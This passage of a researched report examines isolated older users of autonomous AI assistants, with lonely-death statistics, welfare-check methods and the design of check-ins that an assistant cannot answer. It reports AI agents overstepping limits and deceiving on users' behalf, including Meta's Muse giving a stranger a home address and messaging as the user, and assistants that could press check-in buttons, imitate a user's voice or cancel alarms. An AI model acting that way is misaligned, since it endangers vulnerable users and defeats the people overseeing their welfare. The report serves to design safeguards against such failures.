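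Evidence on accuracy comes mostly from other kinds of records. The National Academies describe a program that searched the clinical notes of 1,057 prostate cancer patients for phrases such as "lack companionship". It flagged 40 cases of social isolation, of which 36 (90%) were correct. Reviewers found one missed case in a sample of the unflagged notes, but they did not check the rest, so the total number of misses is unknown. The program could also find isolation only where a clinician had written it down. The 36 cases are about 3% of the patients, a far lower share than questionnaires find among older people, although the groups may not be comparable.

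Message records can also mislead. A man who sees his brother every morning may have an empty inbox, and a woman may appear to have a close friend when her only correspondent is a romance scammer. Counting messages is therefore most useful as a check on the interview. If a user names a niece who last wrote two years ago, the interviewer can ask about her.

Reading someone's messages to find out whether they have friends is also a serious invasion of privacy, even if only a program reads them. The resulting record is dangerous because a burglar or scammer could use a file showing that nobody would miss the user for nine days. The National Academies warn that companies could exploit technology that identifies isolated people to sell them things. The assistant's own model could misuse the file too. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out suggestible users from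 clues in their background information.

The interview notes carry the same risk, so they should stay on paper or in an account that the assistant cannot open. This keeps a ready-made list of easy targets away from anyone who breaks into the assistant, although an assistant that reads the inbox could still work out much of how isolated the user is. Writing down less also helps. The names and phone numbers of two people who would come are more useful in an emergency than the label "isolated", and they reveal less to a thief.

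### Stigma and paternalism

Many people would dislike these questions. Kharicha, Iliffe and colleagues (2017), in *What do older people experiencing loneliness think about primary care*, interviewed 28 lonely people aged 65 and over in England. According to the National Academies, many of them considered loneliness a private matter to manage on their own and found the label stigmatizing. Most participants in *Experiences and meaning of loneliness beyond age and group identity* found loneliness hard to admit because of shame.

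Questions about isolation can also be paternalistic, since some people live alone by choice and want no help. The National Academies describe a study by Tong and colleagues in which more than 70% of the patients who agreed to screening reported at least one social need, but only 3% of those reporting a need accepted help.

The best way to avoid stigma is to ask every user the same questions as a routine part of setting up the assistant, so that nobody is told they look lonely. The National Academies favor assessing everyone in a medical practice for a similar reason, and they cite a study in which a strong majority of adults considered questions about social risks appropriate. The *Canadian Clinical Guidelines on Social Isolation and Loneliness in Older Adults* recommend targeted screening instead. That may suit a busy clinic, but for assistants it would miss people such as a man who lives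 with his wife but is isolated because she has advanced dementia.

The wording probably helps as well, since "Who has a key?" is about practical arrangements, while "How often do you feel left out?" invites people to admit something personal. No study has compared how people react to the two questions.

Asking every user about isolation does not fully answer the charge of paternalism, because a competent adult may still refuse to answer. Users who refuse should still get the assistant. Whoever sets it up can assume that harm would go undiscovered for a long time and choose precautions accordingly. These precautions mostly restrict the assistant rather than the user's social life, so they are easier to justify than pressing someone who is content alone to socialize. If dementia prevents the user from answering, a trusted relative can help, but a second person should confirm what the relative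 says about the user's money.

### When to ask again

The answers can go out of date in a day, for example if the only neighbor with a key dies and the time to discovery changes. Loneliness is fairly stable, and Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores a year apart. The National Academies recommend assessing older people periodically and paying attention to those at higher risk after losing someone important, moving or falling ill. They found no research on how often to assess them. Every six months, and after any of these events, is a reasonable guess.

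Bereavement often removes the person who would have noticed a problem. A widow who would have named her husband in answer to the first four questions may now have no one to name. She may also attract swindlers. NCEA cites a survey in which 34% of people who reported doorstep scams had recently been bereaved, but this is weak evidence because there is no comparison group. The New York finding on new financial abuse among people who had come to live alone is another reason to ask the questions again soon after a death.

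A user who moves leaves behind the neighbors and shopkeepers who knew their habits, even if the move brings them closer to family. Illness can end the errands and club meetings where people expected to see the user. NCEA reports that people who have not driven in the past year have twice the risk of social isolation. After a hospital stay, a neighbor who sees dark windows may assume for a while that the user has not come home yet.

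A change in the assistant's duties can affect how isolated a user is as much as a death, a move or an illness can. If the assistant starts answering texts from the user's daughter in March, an estimate of isolation made in January is no longer correct.

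## How long absences go unnoticed, and how well welfare checks work

People's estimates of how soon somebody would miss them are guesses. Deaths at home give the best data on actual times to discovery, because a doctor can estimate when the person died and the police know when somebody found the body. Japan counts these deaths nationally and calls them *kodokushi*, which Ryall (2026), in *Japan*, translates as "lonely deaths".

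### National figures from Japan

Japanese police handled 204,562 bodies in 2025. According to *Living Alone and Dying Unseen in Japan*, 76,941 of these people had died alone in their own homes. The last row of the table comes from the Cabinet Office's *令和７年孤立死者数の推計について* (2026), and the other rows come from Lam Anh's *Japan warns of the situation of elderly people dying alone at home* (2026).

| Time from death to discovery | People in 2025 | Share |
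|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 day | 28,398 | 36.9% |
| 2 to 3 days | 15,865 | 20.6% |
| 4 to 7 days | 10,456 | 13.6% |
| 8 days or more | 22,222 | 28.9% |

The Cabinet Office counts a death as "isolated" if nobody finds the body for eight days. *孤立死者数の推計方法等について* (2025) explains that such a person probably had no contact for at least a week with anyone who would worry about not reaching them. The Cabinet Office accepts that this rule of thumb will sometimes be wrong in either direction. The police figures also include some suspected crimes and leave out people whose family doctor signed the death certificate without involving the police. Many of those patients were probably found early because they had a doctor who knew them, so the true share of late discoveries may be somewhat below 28.9%.

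More than half of the 76,941 people were found within three days, but the average time to discovery is much longer. The National Police Agency's *警察取扱死体のうち、自宅において死亡した一人暮らしの者* (2024) gives finer intervals for 37,227 people living alone who died at home in the first half of 2024. Of these, 130 were not found for more than a year. The average is about 14 days if we use the midpoint of each interval and count the longest as one year. Even if we use the shortest time in every interval, it is about nine days.

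That average is high mainly because about one person in ten lay undiscovered for more than a month. These people account for roughly 70% of all the undiscovered days. The simple model of harm depends on the average, so a typical case understates the harm. At $400 a day, three days of fraudulent payments cost $1,200 and fourteen days cost $5,600.

Among people who died alone at home in 2025, the oldest were less likely to go unnoticed for long. Of those aged 85 and over, 12% lay undiscovered for eight days or more, compared with 32% of those aged 75 to 79 and about 35% of those under 65. This may be because more carers and nurses visit the oldest people at home.

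### Who waits longest

Two local studies looked at what else predicts a late discovery. *A descriptive study of solitary death in Yokohama City* (Kakiuchi, Nagao and colleagues, 2019) combined death certificates, which give marital status and cause of death, with ambulance records, which helped estimate how long each person had been dead. Neither source had names, so the researchers matched records by date, place, age and sex. They began with 1,890 people who had died at home in 2013 and whose deaths a medical examiner had investigated and judged natural.

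The researchers matched 1,503 of these cases, of which 349 (23%) had taken three days or more to discover. The true share is probably higher, because some bodies were too decomposed for anyone to record the age or sex needed for a match. If all 387 unmatched cases were late discoveries, the share would be 39%.

People who had never married had 3.05 times the odds of a late discovery (interval 2.27 to 4.10). The odds ratio was 2.48 for people who died of liver disease and 1.80 for men. Being 65 or older made no clear difference. According to comments in the ambulance records, relatives on regular visits made many of the early discoveries.

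The Kyoto study, *Alcohol abuse as a potential risk factor of solitary death* (Miyamori, Kamitani and colleagues, 2022), examined 235 unexpected deaths from a forensic database, all of people who lived alone. In 107 cases (46%), nobody found the body for more than a week. That is well above the national share, probably in part because forensic doctors see only some of these deaths and tend to get the less straightforward ones.

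Of the people who had abused alcohol, 62% were discovered late, compared with 39% of the others. After adjustment for age, income, health and other differences, those who had abused alcohol were 1.50 times as likely to go undiscovered for over a week. This figure fell to 1.25 (interval 1.00 to 1.56) when the researchers statistically filled in missing data for another 180 people. The adjusted ratio for people on welfare was higher, at 1.78.

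Having relatives helped little. Of the 199 people in Kyoto with living relatives, 44% lay undiscovered for more than a week, compared with 56% of the 36 who had none, a difference that could be chance. A relative's name on a form is therefore weak evidence that anyone would notice an absence. Neither study can show cause, since heavy drinking may drive friends away or follow from losing them. Still, a single man of 58 who drinks and lives on welfare may need a check more than a widow of 88 whose nurse visits every week.

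### South Korea, England and Wales

South Korea recorded 3,924 lonely deaths in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *She studies lonely deaths — and shared her door code with a neighbor* (2026). The researcher it profiles, Song In-joo, counts a death as lonely if the person had almost no social connections and nobody found them for at least three days. Japan does not require evidence that the person lacked connections, so the two countries' figures are not comparable. Song found that family members discovered only about 27% of the deaths.

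*A deathly silence*, a 2023 paper in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, measured undiscovered deaths in England and Wales indirectly. It counted deaths that doctors had recorded as unattended or of unknown cause, since decomposition often makes the cause impossible to establish. The rate of these deaths rose between 1979 and 2020, especially among men, while mortality from all other causes fell. The study suggests that more people are lying undiscovered after death, but it has no data on how long they go unnoticed, and changes in how doctors complete death certificates could explain part of the rise.

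### When housemates tell nobody

The Japanese national figures leave out people who lived with others, on the assumption that few of them go undiscovered. *Forensic Characteristics of Body Abandonment by Housemates in Japan* (Naito, Kakiuchi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,179 legal autopsies, 125 of them on bodies from shared homes. Housemates did not report the body at once in 45 of those 125 cases, reported it promptly in 55, and may not have found it themselves in the other 25.

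These proportions cannot be applied to ordinary households, because legal autopsies deal with suspicious deaths and failing to report a body is itself suspicious. Eleven of the 45 cases were suspected homicides. Many of the delays were also short. The cases involved 56 delays, because some homes had several people who failed to report. Of these delays, 23 lasted less than a day and 30 lasted at least four days, including seven that lasted at least 90.

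Having a husband or son at home does not always ensure that a death is reported quickly. In 17 of 55 instances, the housemate had not recognized that there was a body, and in eight, the housemate was in shock. The longest delays tended to involve housemates whom the researchers classed as *hikikomori*, people who have withdrawn from society, many of them unemployed adults living with their parents. Of 20 such housemates, 17 had delays of four days or more, and only one eventually reported the death.

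Outsiders prompted 34 of the 55 reports, 30 of them after someone lost contact and came to look. A full mailbox prompted two reports, a smell prompted one, and unpaid rent prompted none. A regular visitor or caller from outside is therefore worth having even in a home with two people.

### Why deaths are an imperfect guide

All these figures are measured from the time of death. Suppose a woman lies on her bathroom floor for two days, dies there, and her son finds her the next morning. She counts as discovered within a day, although the delay that matters is the two days when someone could have saved her.

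People who die alone are also an unrepresentative group. Heavy drinkers, for example, may die younger and have fewer friends, so they are probably overrepresented. Someone who falls ill can often phone for help, which would make discovery faster than in the death figures. But they may also send a cheerful text that delays a visit their silence would have prompted.

Confusion is harder to measure because the usual statistics count only people whom somebody reports missing. Japanese police received reports of 17,345 missing people with known or suspected dementia in 2025, according to Jiji Press' *17,345 Dementia Sufferers Reported Missing in Japan in 2025* (2026). Of these, 573 were found dead. Reports from residents, care facilities and other members of the public led to about 47% of the discoveries, compared with 17% for police patrols and questioning.

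Data on unnoticed deaths fit fraud least well. They can support an estimate of how long a person's silence would go unnoticed, but not of how long missing money would, because a fraud victim still answers the phone and may sound happier than usual. A neighbor will eventually notice a smell or a pile of newspapers after a death, but has no such sign when money leaves an account. The Cabinet Office's 2026 white paper on aging counts 14,232 cases in 2025 in which swindlers used phone calls and similar remote methods against people aged 65 or over, but its tables do not record how long each fraud lasted.

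### How the main checks work

A welfare check needs something that raises the alarm and somebody who responds. The common types differ mainly in the first.

| Check | What raises the alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily reassurance call | No answer at the agreed hour | A user who says that all is well when it isn't |
| Postal or utility worker | Uncollected mail, no answer at the door | Anything that happens between rounds |
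| Home sensor | No movement, or an unopened fridge | Confusion in someone who still moves around |
| Wearable device | A fall or an abnormal pulse | A fall while the device is on its charger |
| Police welfare check | A request from a worried person | Anyone whom nobody worries about |
| Automated call by AI | No answer, or a worrying one | A problem the user hides or does not recognize |
| "Are You Dead?" | Two missed daily check-ins | The first two days |

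A buyer judging any of these would want to know how many emergencies it caught and missed, how many false alarms it raised, what it cost, and whether it changed how lonely people felt. Providers should be able to supply at least the first three. Counts of calls made or devices sold don't measure any of these.

#### Calls and visits

In a telephone reassurance service, a volunteer or a machine calls a person at a set time every day. If nobody answers after a few attempts, the service contacts a relative or neighbor, and then the police. *Solitary death and new lifestyles during and after COVID-19* (Nakazawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in Japan's Iwate Prefecture in which older people make the call themselves. They phone in one of four reports, from "I'm fine" to "I need some help", and the system passes it to a monitoring center and the family.

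Weekly calls leave long gaps. Gu's (2026) investigation of isolated deaths in South Korea, *10명 중 1명 공적 지원받았는데도 ‘지키진 못했다’*, opens with an unemployed man in his fifties in Busan who had cirrhosis and diabetes. An official who knew he was at risk phoned him about once a week. According to the headline, one person in ten had received public support that failed to protect them. This shows that being on an official's list is not enough, but not that calls are useless, because people saved by calls would not appear in a study of deaths.

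Calls may also leave people as isolated as before. South Korea identified about 110,000 more people at risk of an isolated death in 2025, according to Jang's *2025년 ‘고립사 위험자’ 11만명 찾아냈다* (2026). Seven in ten of those who received support got check-ins, but only 14% got help building social ties. Services that offer company can also work as welfare checks, since a driver who comes to pick someone up will notice if nobody answers the door. Ryall describes a Japanese charity whose volunteers drive older people to the bank or the hospital, and one volunteer says that passengers often call the pickup the best part of their day.

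Postal workers can knock on doors during their rounds, and other workers who pass the house can look for signs of trouble. Nakazawa and colleagues describe Japanese schemes that rely on newspaper carriers and on gas and electricity workers. These workers are not trained in health care, so they need one place to report to. In Tochigi Prefecture, a shared network connects utility companies with the police, local governments and welfare officers.

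Nakazawa and colleagues call such local schemes relatively effective, but report no detection or false-alarm rates. They think the schemes suit rural areas, where neighbors already know one another, better than cities. The schemes also depend on signs visible from outside the home, so they may miss trouble when someone reads the newspaper online and has a remotely read meter.

#### Sensors and wearables

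The main advantage of sensors over a phone call is that they can work without any action from the user. A wristband can register a fall even if the wearer is unconscious. According to Nakazawa and colleagues, such devices can raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking an excited arm movement for a fall, and they can miss a real emergency because the battery is flat, the signal is poor or the wearer has taken the device off. Too many false alarms waste responders' time and lead them to ignore later ones.

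The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An automated call at 3 a.m. may persuade someone to stop wearing the wristband, while a video call from a case worker they already know might be welcome. Nakazawa and colleagues also worry that landlords could require older tenants to wear a device, and argue that wearing one should remain voluntary.

Data on tracking devices offer a little evidence of how quickly missing people can be found. In Japan, GPS and similar tools located 139 missing people with dementia in 2025, more than 80% of them on the day police accepted the report, according to News On Japan's *17,345 People With Dementia Go Missing in Japan Last Year* (2026). That is encouraging, but a family that buys a tracker is probably also quick to notice when someone is missing.

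#### Police checks and automated calls

Police in many countries will go to a home if somebody reports a concern. An officer may look through the windows, ask the neighbors or force the door. In Rotterdam, police on a welfare check saw a man's body through a rear window and concluded that he might have been dead for a year. DutchReview's *Rotterdam man died alone in his house* reports that mail from November 2022 was inside. The case illustrates the main weakness of welfare checks: they start only when somebody worries enough to ask for one. A single case cannot show how often the checks find an emergency.

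Automated AI calls make daily contact cheaper. The software phones the user, asks how they are, and alerts a person if the user misses the call or gives a worrying answer. Unlike a recorded message, it can ask follow-up questions, such as whether the user has eaten. Like any phone call, it can miss a problem the user hides, and a fraud victim who has promised a swindler to keep quiet may hide the fraud from software as readily as from a volunteer.

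### "Are You Dead?"

The simplest check, a Chinese phone app called "Are You Dead?", has attracted the most attention. The user taps a button once a day. If the user misses two check-ins in a row, the app emails a chosen contact on the third day, according to Ng (2026), in *‘Are You Dead?’*. The app reached the top of Apple's chart of paid apps in China in January 2026, and its makers have since renamed it Demumu.

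Sixth Tone's *China’s Viral New App Is a Safety Tool Called ‘Are You Dead?’* (2026) gives the app's price as about 8 yuan, or roughly $1. The makers told a newspaper that the number of paying users had grown 200-fold, which shows demand but not how many people the app has helped rescue.

Some users complained that an email on the third day is more of a death notice than a call for help, and for a stroke or a broken hip they are right. But if all 76,941 people in the Japanese figures had used the app, and every contact had read the email and visited immediately, up to 32,678 people, the 42% whom nobody found for four days or more, could have been found sooner. Even that estimate is optimistic, because many Chinese users rarely check email. The makers said they were looking into text messages.

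Waiting for a second missed check-in reduces false alarms. Suppose a healthy user forgets to tap the button on one day in fifty. An alert after every missed day would raise about seven false alarms a year, while an alert after two missed days in a row would raise about one every seven years if lapses were independent. Real lapses cluster, because a broken phone or a week without phone signal causes several in a row, so the two-day rule would raise false alarms more often than this estimate.

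The app cannot help a user who has nobody to name as an emergency contact. "The problem is who my emergency contact should be," one user wrote on the Chinese social network Weibo. Kenneth Badertscher, a 64-year-old widower in Arizona, uses a similar app, Snug Safety, with two neighbors in his apartment building, and they act as one another's contacts. To his surprise, it brought them closer, according to NPR's *Here's why people say they're using 'Are You Dead?'* (2026). Another user, Johnny Miller, said of his daily check-in that "it's almost like someone cares". These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a check-in between neighbors might reduce isolation a little as well as detect emergencies.

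A nearby contact can also reach the home faster than a relative in another city, but they need a way to get in. Song, who has analyzed police records of 20,000 unattended deaths, has given a neighbor her own door code.

### When the assistant is the first to notice

An autonomous assistant could be faster than any of these checks. The 78-year-old's assistant has data on whether she has opened the front door, changed the heating or answered her messages, and a job that runs every 30 minutes could compare this with her usual habits. If she fell at eight in the morning, the assistant could ask by nine whether she was all right and phone her daughter by ten. It could also check her calendar to see if she was away, avoiding some of the false alarms that a simple app raises. For a recluse with no visitors, the assistant might be the only way to detect inactivity.

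This is a reason to give an isolated person an assistant, and it could shorten delays considerably even if it took days to raise the alarm. If an assistant had alerted a responsive neighbor whenever a death went undiscovered for seven days, the average time to discovery in the Japanese police figures for early 2024 would have fallen from about 14 days to between three and four. The drop is so large because a few very long delays raise the average a lot.

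The same assistant can also make a user's silence harder to detect. In the cases that Naito and colleagues studied, outsiders usually came to the house because they had lost contact with the resident. An assistant that keeps answering texts removes that reason to visit. It also removes other signs that something is wrong if it pays the rent and cancels the newspaper.

An assistant might also fail when its user needs it. A power cut or an expired payment for the model could stop it without warning, and the fault that makes it send money to the wrong account could also affect its alerts. If the daughter relies on those alerts, she may assume all is well when she gets none, and call less often than she did before the assistant arrived.

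## Setting up a check-in the assistant cannot answer

A check-in is a regular test of whether a person is well, with a set response if the person doesn't pass. Cheap check-ins accept a tap on a screen or a short reply as proof, and an autonomous assistant with access to the user's phone and email can supply either. It could press the daily button in the app "Are You Dead?", text "all fine" to a volunteer, or tell the user's worried daughter that her mother has gone to bed early.

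None of this requires ill intent. In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews gadgets in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was not there and knew nothing about it. According to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Muse shared the address because Robb had granted it an "always allow" permission at the start. He had assumed that it would still ask him first.

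This is one anecdote about a keyboard. But telling a stranger at the door "I'm here" is similar to telling a daughter "I'm fine", and an agent that handles someone's messages may treat a check-in as one more message to deal with. OpenAI's competing agents, called dots, each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Such an agent could keep replying during a power cut at the user's home.

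Users should tell the assistant to leave check-ins alone, but it may lose that instruction. Summer Yue's assistant lost an equally clear one when it summarized a long conversation. A check-in is therefore safer if it depends on something the assistant cannot access. The assistant can still raise an alarm, for example by reporting that the front door hasn't opened since yesterday, but it should never cancel one.

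### Keeping the assistant out

#### A separate device or channel

The simplest remedy is a device with no connection to the assistant, such as a landline, a cheap second phone, or a wall-mounted button with its own mobile connection. A second app on the same phone does not solve the problem if the assistant can operate the phone.

An assistant may be able to read a check-in sent by text, because many computers display the texts that arrive on their owner's phone. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta replied that users must first turn on two settings. Grantham-Philips reports that in October 2026 Apple announced new controls on what agents can reach on a Mac. Whoever is right about Aten's computer, a text is a poor check-in for anyone whose assistant uses a computer that shows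 their messages.

The assistant could also interfere with the check-in through the device's account. If the wall button's maker emails the user after a missed check-in, with a link to confirm that all is well, the assistant could click the link. It could also reset the password, or cancel the service because the user asked it to cut household bills. The account should therefore be in someone else's name and use that person's email address and bank card. Even then, a button press shows only that someone in the house pressed it.

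#### A live voice or a visit

A friend can learn more from a phone call than from a tap. They may notice that the user is slurring their speech or has lost track of the day. But an assistant may be able to take the call, and software can imitate the user's voice from a recording. Voicemail greetings and family videos provide plenty of recordings.

An assistant is unlikely to imitate its user by accident, but a swindler or a controlling relative might set it up to do so. The user might too, if she is tired of the phone and wants the assistant to take calls in her voice. Video calls are not much safer than voice calls, since software can fake video too. The caller can hang up and dial a landline that the assistant can't answer, which works unless someone has forwarded the calls.

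A visit is the hardest check-in to fake, provided that the visitor sees the user. An assistant with access to a video doorbell could answer for the user, thanking a neighbor for soup and asking her to leave it on the step. Visits also take the most time. Fifteen minutes a day adds up to about 91 hours a year, while a weekly visit of the same length takes 13 hours but can leave a gap of seven days. For most people, a daily button press combined with a weekly visit is more realistic than daily visits. If the assistant or anyone else has been pressing the button for the user, the weekly visit limits the deception to a week.

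#### A question the assistant has no data to answer

The caller can ask something that only the user would know, but such questions are hard to find when the assistant has read twenty years of the user's email. The name of a childhood dog may be in a letter to a cousin, and last Sunday's lunch may be in a photograph. Removing the assistant's access later does not make these questions safe again. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen.

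A secret created for the purpose is better. The daughter could write thirty numbered words on two paper cards, keep one, and leave the other in her mother's bedside drawer. When she calls, she picks a number and her mother reads out the word. Each word works only once, since the assistant may be listening. The daughter should choose the number during the call, because an assistant that had it in advance could ask her mother for the word beforehand and later answer in her place. If the assistant passes the question on during the call and reads back the reply, the check still works, since her mother must have been awake to answer.

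The check-in's weakness is that it depends on the user, who may lose the card, misread it, or find the procedure insulting. Someone with dementia may fail even on a good day and cause a false alarm. Anyone else in the house can read the card, so a correct answer does not rule out interference by, for example, a nephew who lives there. Adding a word that means "I can't talk freely" would help a little in that case.

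#### Alerts from someone other than the provider

If the company that runs the assistant also runs the check-in, one outage or unpaid bill can stop both. The company also has some commercial reason not to report that its own product has gone wrong. Both problems are avoided if a separate company, a relative who sets an alarm as a reminder, or a local charity runs the check-in.

Whoever runs the check-in, it should send an alert when an expected morning signal doesn't arrive. If the system breaks, this will cause a false alarm, which is annoying but safer than sending nothing, as a system that alerts only when it detects trouble would. The separate company can still fail, because if its own server stops, it may neither receive the signal nor send the alert. A buyer should ask who would notice. The company will also hold a list of people who live alone and when they last responded, which a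 burglar could use.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI began to release an alert feature called Trusted Contact in May 2026. It is the best-known case of a chatbot's provider telling another person that a user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe how it works:

1. The user names one adult in the settings and gives that person's email address.
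2. The person has a week to accept. If they decline or do not answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems look for talk of suicide or self-harm that suggests a serious danger. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
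5. If the staff think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to get in touch. It includes no transcript.

Much of this feature is worth copying. The contact has agreed to the role and knows what it involves, a person reviews each case before anyone gets a worrying message, and the user's conversations stay private. The feature also addresses a problem that visitors may miss, as with Sophie Rottenberg, whose family saw her often but did not know what she had told a chatbot.

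OpenAI's feature leaves an isolated user of an assistant unprotected against most of what can go wrong. It covers only suicide and self-harm, so a stroke or a drained bank account would not trigger it. Silence would not trigger it either, because the process starts with something the user writes. If the imagined 78-year-old falls in the bathroom and stops using ChatGPT, the automated systems have no new messages to check. OpenAI does not overstate what the feature does, and its help page warns people not to rely on it as an emergency service.

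A user with nobody to name cannot turn the feature on, and others may not want to name anyone. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubts that a chatbot can help them past this. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would prefer that the feature be offered to all users before any emergency.

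In September 2026, a colleague of NPR's reporter opened ChatGPT for the first time and saw no mention of Trusted Contact during setup. When she asked about it, the chatbot first suggested she might be thinking of another app. She was using the voice version, where Trusted Contact does not work, though OpenAI says it is working on this. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

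### How many missed check-ins to wait for

Sending an alert after the first missed check-in gets help to the user soonest, but it also causes the most false alarms. Suppose the 78-year-old is meant to press a button every morning but forgets on 5% of days when she is well, and whether she forgets one day doesn't affect the next. Sending an alert after one miss would then cause about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365).

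Requiring two misses in a row makes false alarms much rarer. The average wait for a false alarm is then (1 + 0.05) / 0.05², which is 420 days, or about 14 months. If three misses in a row are required, the average wait is (1 + 0.05 + 0.05²) / 0.05³, which is 8,420 days, or about 23 years.

The drawback is a longer delay after a real collapse. If she is equally likely to collapse at any hour, the next check-in is half a day away on average, and each further missed check-in adds a full day to the delay.

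| Alert after | False alarms if each day is independent | False alarms if lapses come in runs | Average delay after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 18 a year | 18 a year | 0.5 days |
| Two in a row | One every 14 months | About 6 a year | 1.5 days |
| Three in a row | One every 23 years | 2 or 3 a year | 2.5 days |

The third column is closer to real life, because the flu or a broken button can cause several misses in a row. There, she still misses 5% of days overall, but the chance of a miss rises to 50% on the day after one. The count starts again after each alarm. The 50% is invented, but even a moderate tendency to miss several days together brings the figure far below 23 years.

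Missed pills are a rough comparison for missed check-ins. Touskova, Vytrisalova and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of Non-adherence to Supplementation with Calcium and Vitamin D*, gave 21 women with osteoporosis (median age 76) a bottle that recorded each opening. Over the first three months, the women missed about a third of their daily tablets. Fifteen had at least one gap of three days or more, while the other six missed almost no tablets. With so many missed tablets, long gaps would also occur by chance, so this does not prove that lapses cause further lapses. But the women differed so much that the average is a poor guide to one person, so a family should count the user's own missed check-ins before choosing a rule.

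They should not count too early. The women took their tablets more reliably in the first month than in the second, which Touskova and colleagues attribute to having just signed up for a study. Someone with a new wall button may also use it more reliably for the first few weeks.

False alarms matter because a neighbor who has crossed the street thirty times for nothing may not hurry the next time. Suppose the 78-year-old collapses once every five years. If the alert goes out after one missed check-in, about one alarm in 92 is real. If it goes out after two, the share is nearly one in five when lapses are independent, but only about one in 31 when they come in runs.

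When a user misses a check-in, calling her the same day is usually better than waiting for a second miss. If she hasn't pressed the button by nine, the service calls her landline at ten, and alerts the outside contact only if she doesn't answer. An outside contact is someone other than the user who is told when something seems wrong and can act on it. If she answers four out of five calls when she has merely forgotten, false alarms fall from 18 a year to between three and four. The average delay after a collapse is only about 13 hours. The call has to ring on a phone that the assistant cannot answer, or the assistant will cancel real alarms along with the false ones.

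These rules are all too slow for a stroke, where hours matter, so a user at high risk of one also needs a wearable alarm. The same missed check-ins can also trigger a pause of the assistant. The wait before a pause may reasonably be shorter than the wait before a visit, because a mistaken pause is easier to undo than the damage from forcing a door.

### Choosing the outside contact

The obvious contact for a check-in may be the wrong one, because relatives commit much of the abuse of older people. An abusive contact would be the first to learn that the user is helpless, and he could tell everyone else that she is fine. A nephew who knows a 78-year-old's bank password should therefore not be the only person who can close an alarm, even if he visits often. Someone should ask her about the choice of contact when he is out of the room.

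A second contact from another household helps here, and also when the first is unavailable. If each of two contacts responds within two hours 70% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, at least one responds 91% of the time. A daughter and her husband do not give this benefit, because they go on vacation together. A good pair might be a neighbor with a key, who can be there in five minutes, and a daughter in another city, who knows her mother's doctor and can tell whether an odd reply is normal. The alert should go to the second contact if the first has not confirmed it within an hour.

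Contacts can also become unavailable over time. Kenneth Badertscher, the Arizona widower, and two neighbors act as one another's contacts, but most residents of his building move out after a couple of years, according to Michigan Public. One of the neighbors was relieved to join because she had little contact with her family. If she moves, Badertscher and the other neighbor each lose one of their two contacts. A form can list an outdated contact for years, so each contact should confirm every three months that they still have the key and still want the job.

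Replacing a contact can leave the user without one. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, a Trusted Contact user who wants to correct the contact's phone number has to remove the person and send a new invitation, which the person again has a week to accept. Each account can have only one contact, so the user has none until the person accepts. A family that runs its own check-in can avoid this by adding the new contact before removing the old one.

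ChatGPT also tells a contact when the user removes them. If an assistant or a thief removed the daughter, she would get a notice and could ask her mother about it. But the notice is dangerous for a woman who wants to remove an abusive son without his knowledge. A check-in would be safer if it reported any change to the other contact and not to the person removed.

### Substitutes for users with nobody to name

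Some users have no suitable friend or relative. Jamie Gartner, a writing coach in Syracuse, New York, said in the Michigan Public story that very few people checked on her when she was at her lowest, and that she can go a week without seeing anyone in person. An arrangement like Badertscher's may suit people like her, because a neighbor may agree more readily to a mutual favor. The other options are a paid service, a volunteer or a public agency.

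| Substitute | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Paid monitoring service | Staff at night and on holidays, written response times | Ends when payment ends, staff don't know the user |
| Volunteer from a charity | Gets to know the user, provides company | May be away or leave, seldom available at night |
| Public agency or police | No fee in many places, and police may be able to force the door | Infrequent contact, little patience for false alarms |

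A paid service is probably the best at noticing a missed signal, because a contract can specify what its staff must do if one is missed at three in the morning. The service should hold a key or a door code, since otherwise its staff can only call the police. The fee should not come from an account that the assistant manages.

Volunteers are better at noticing when something is wrong with a person who answers, but they are harder to find where communities are shrinking. Nakazawa and colleagues report that even some rural areas of Japan, where neighborhood schemes have worked best, struggle to keep going as the birthrate falls. A charity should vet its volunteers, because a stranger who regularly visits an isolated person has the same opportunities as a dishonest relative.

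Public agencies are poorly suited to making the first check. Weekly calls from South Korean officials leave gaps of days, and a police force that gets six false alarms a year from one address may respond more slowly to the seventh. Agencies make more sense as the last step, after a service and a volunteer have both failed to reach the user. For the 78-year-old without her daughter, the cheapest workable combination might be a paid button, a charity visitor on Thursdays, and the police if neither the button service nor the visitor can reach her.

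### Signs that a check-in has failed

The clearest sign is a check-in that arrives when the user could not have sent it, for example while she is under anesthetic or her phone is at the repair shop. Anyone who knows about a hospital stay should look at the record for those days. Most other signs are weaker, and each can have an innocent cause:

- Replies come within seconds, or at the same minute every day.
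- Nobody has seen the user or heard her on a landline for two weeks, although her messages are cheerful.
- The user cannot remember a conversation that the contact has in writing.
- Someone has changed the contact's number or the account's email address, and the user doesn't know who.
- A user who used to forget now has a perfect record.

The last sign, a perfect two months, is a reason to visit her but only weak evidence that the assistant has been pressing the button. Someone who forgets on 5% of days has less than a 5% chance of pressing the button 60 days in a row if each day is independent, but about a 20% chance if her lapses come in runs, as in the earlier example.

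Even a check-in that works exactly as designed will miss fraud, so somebody still has to look at the bank statements.

### A drill

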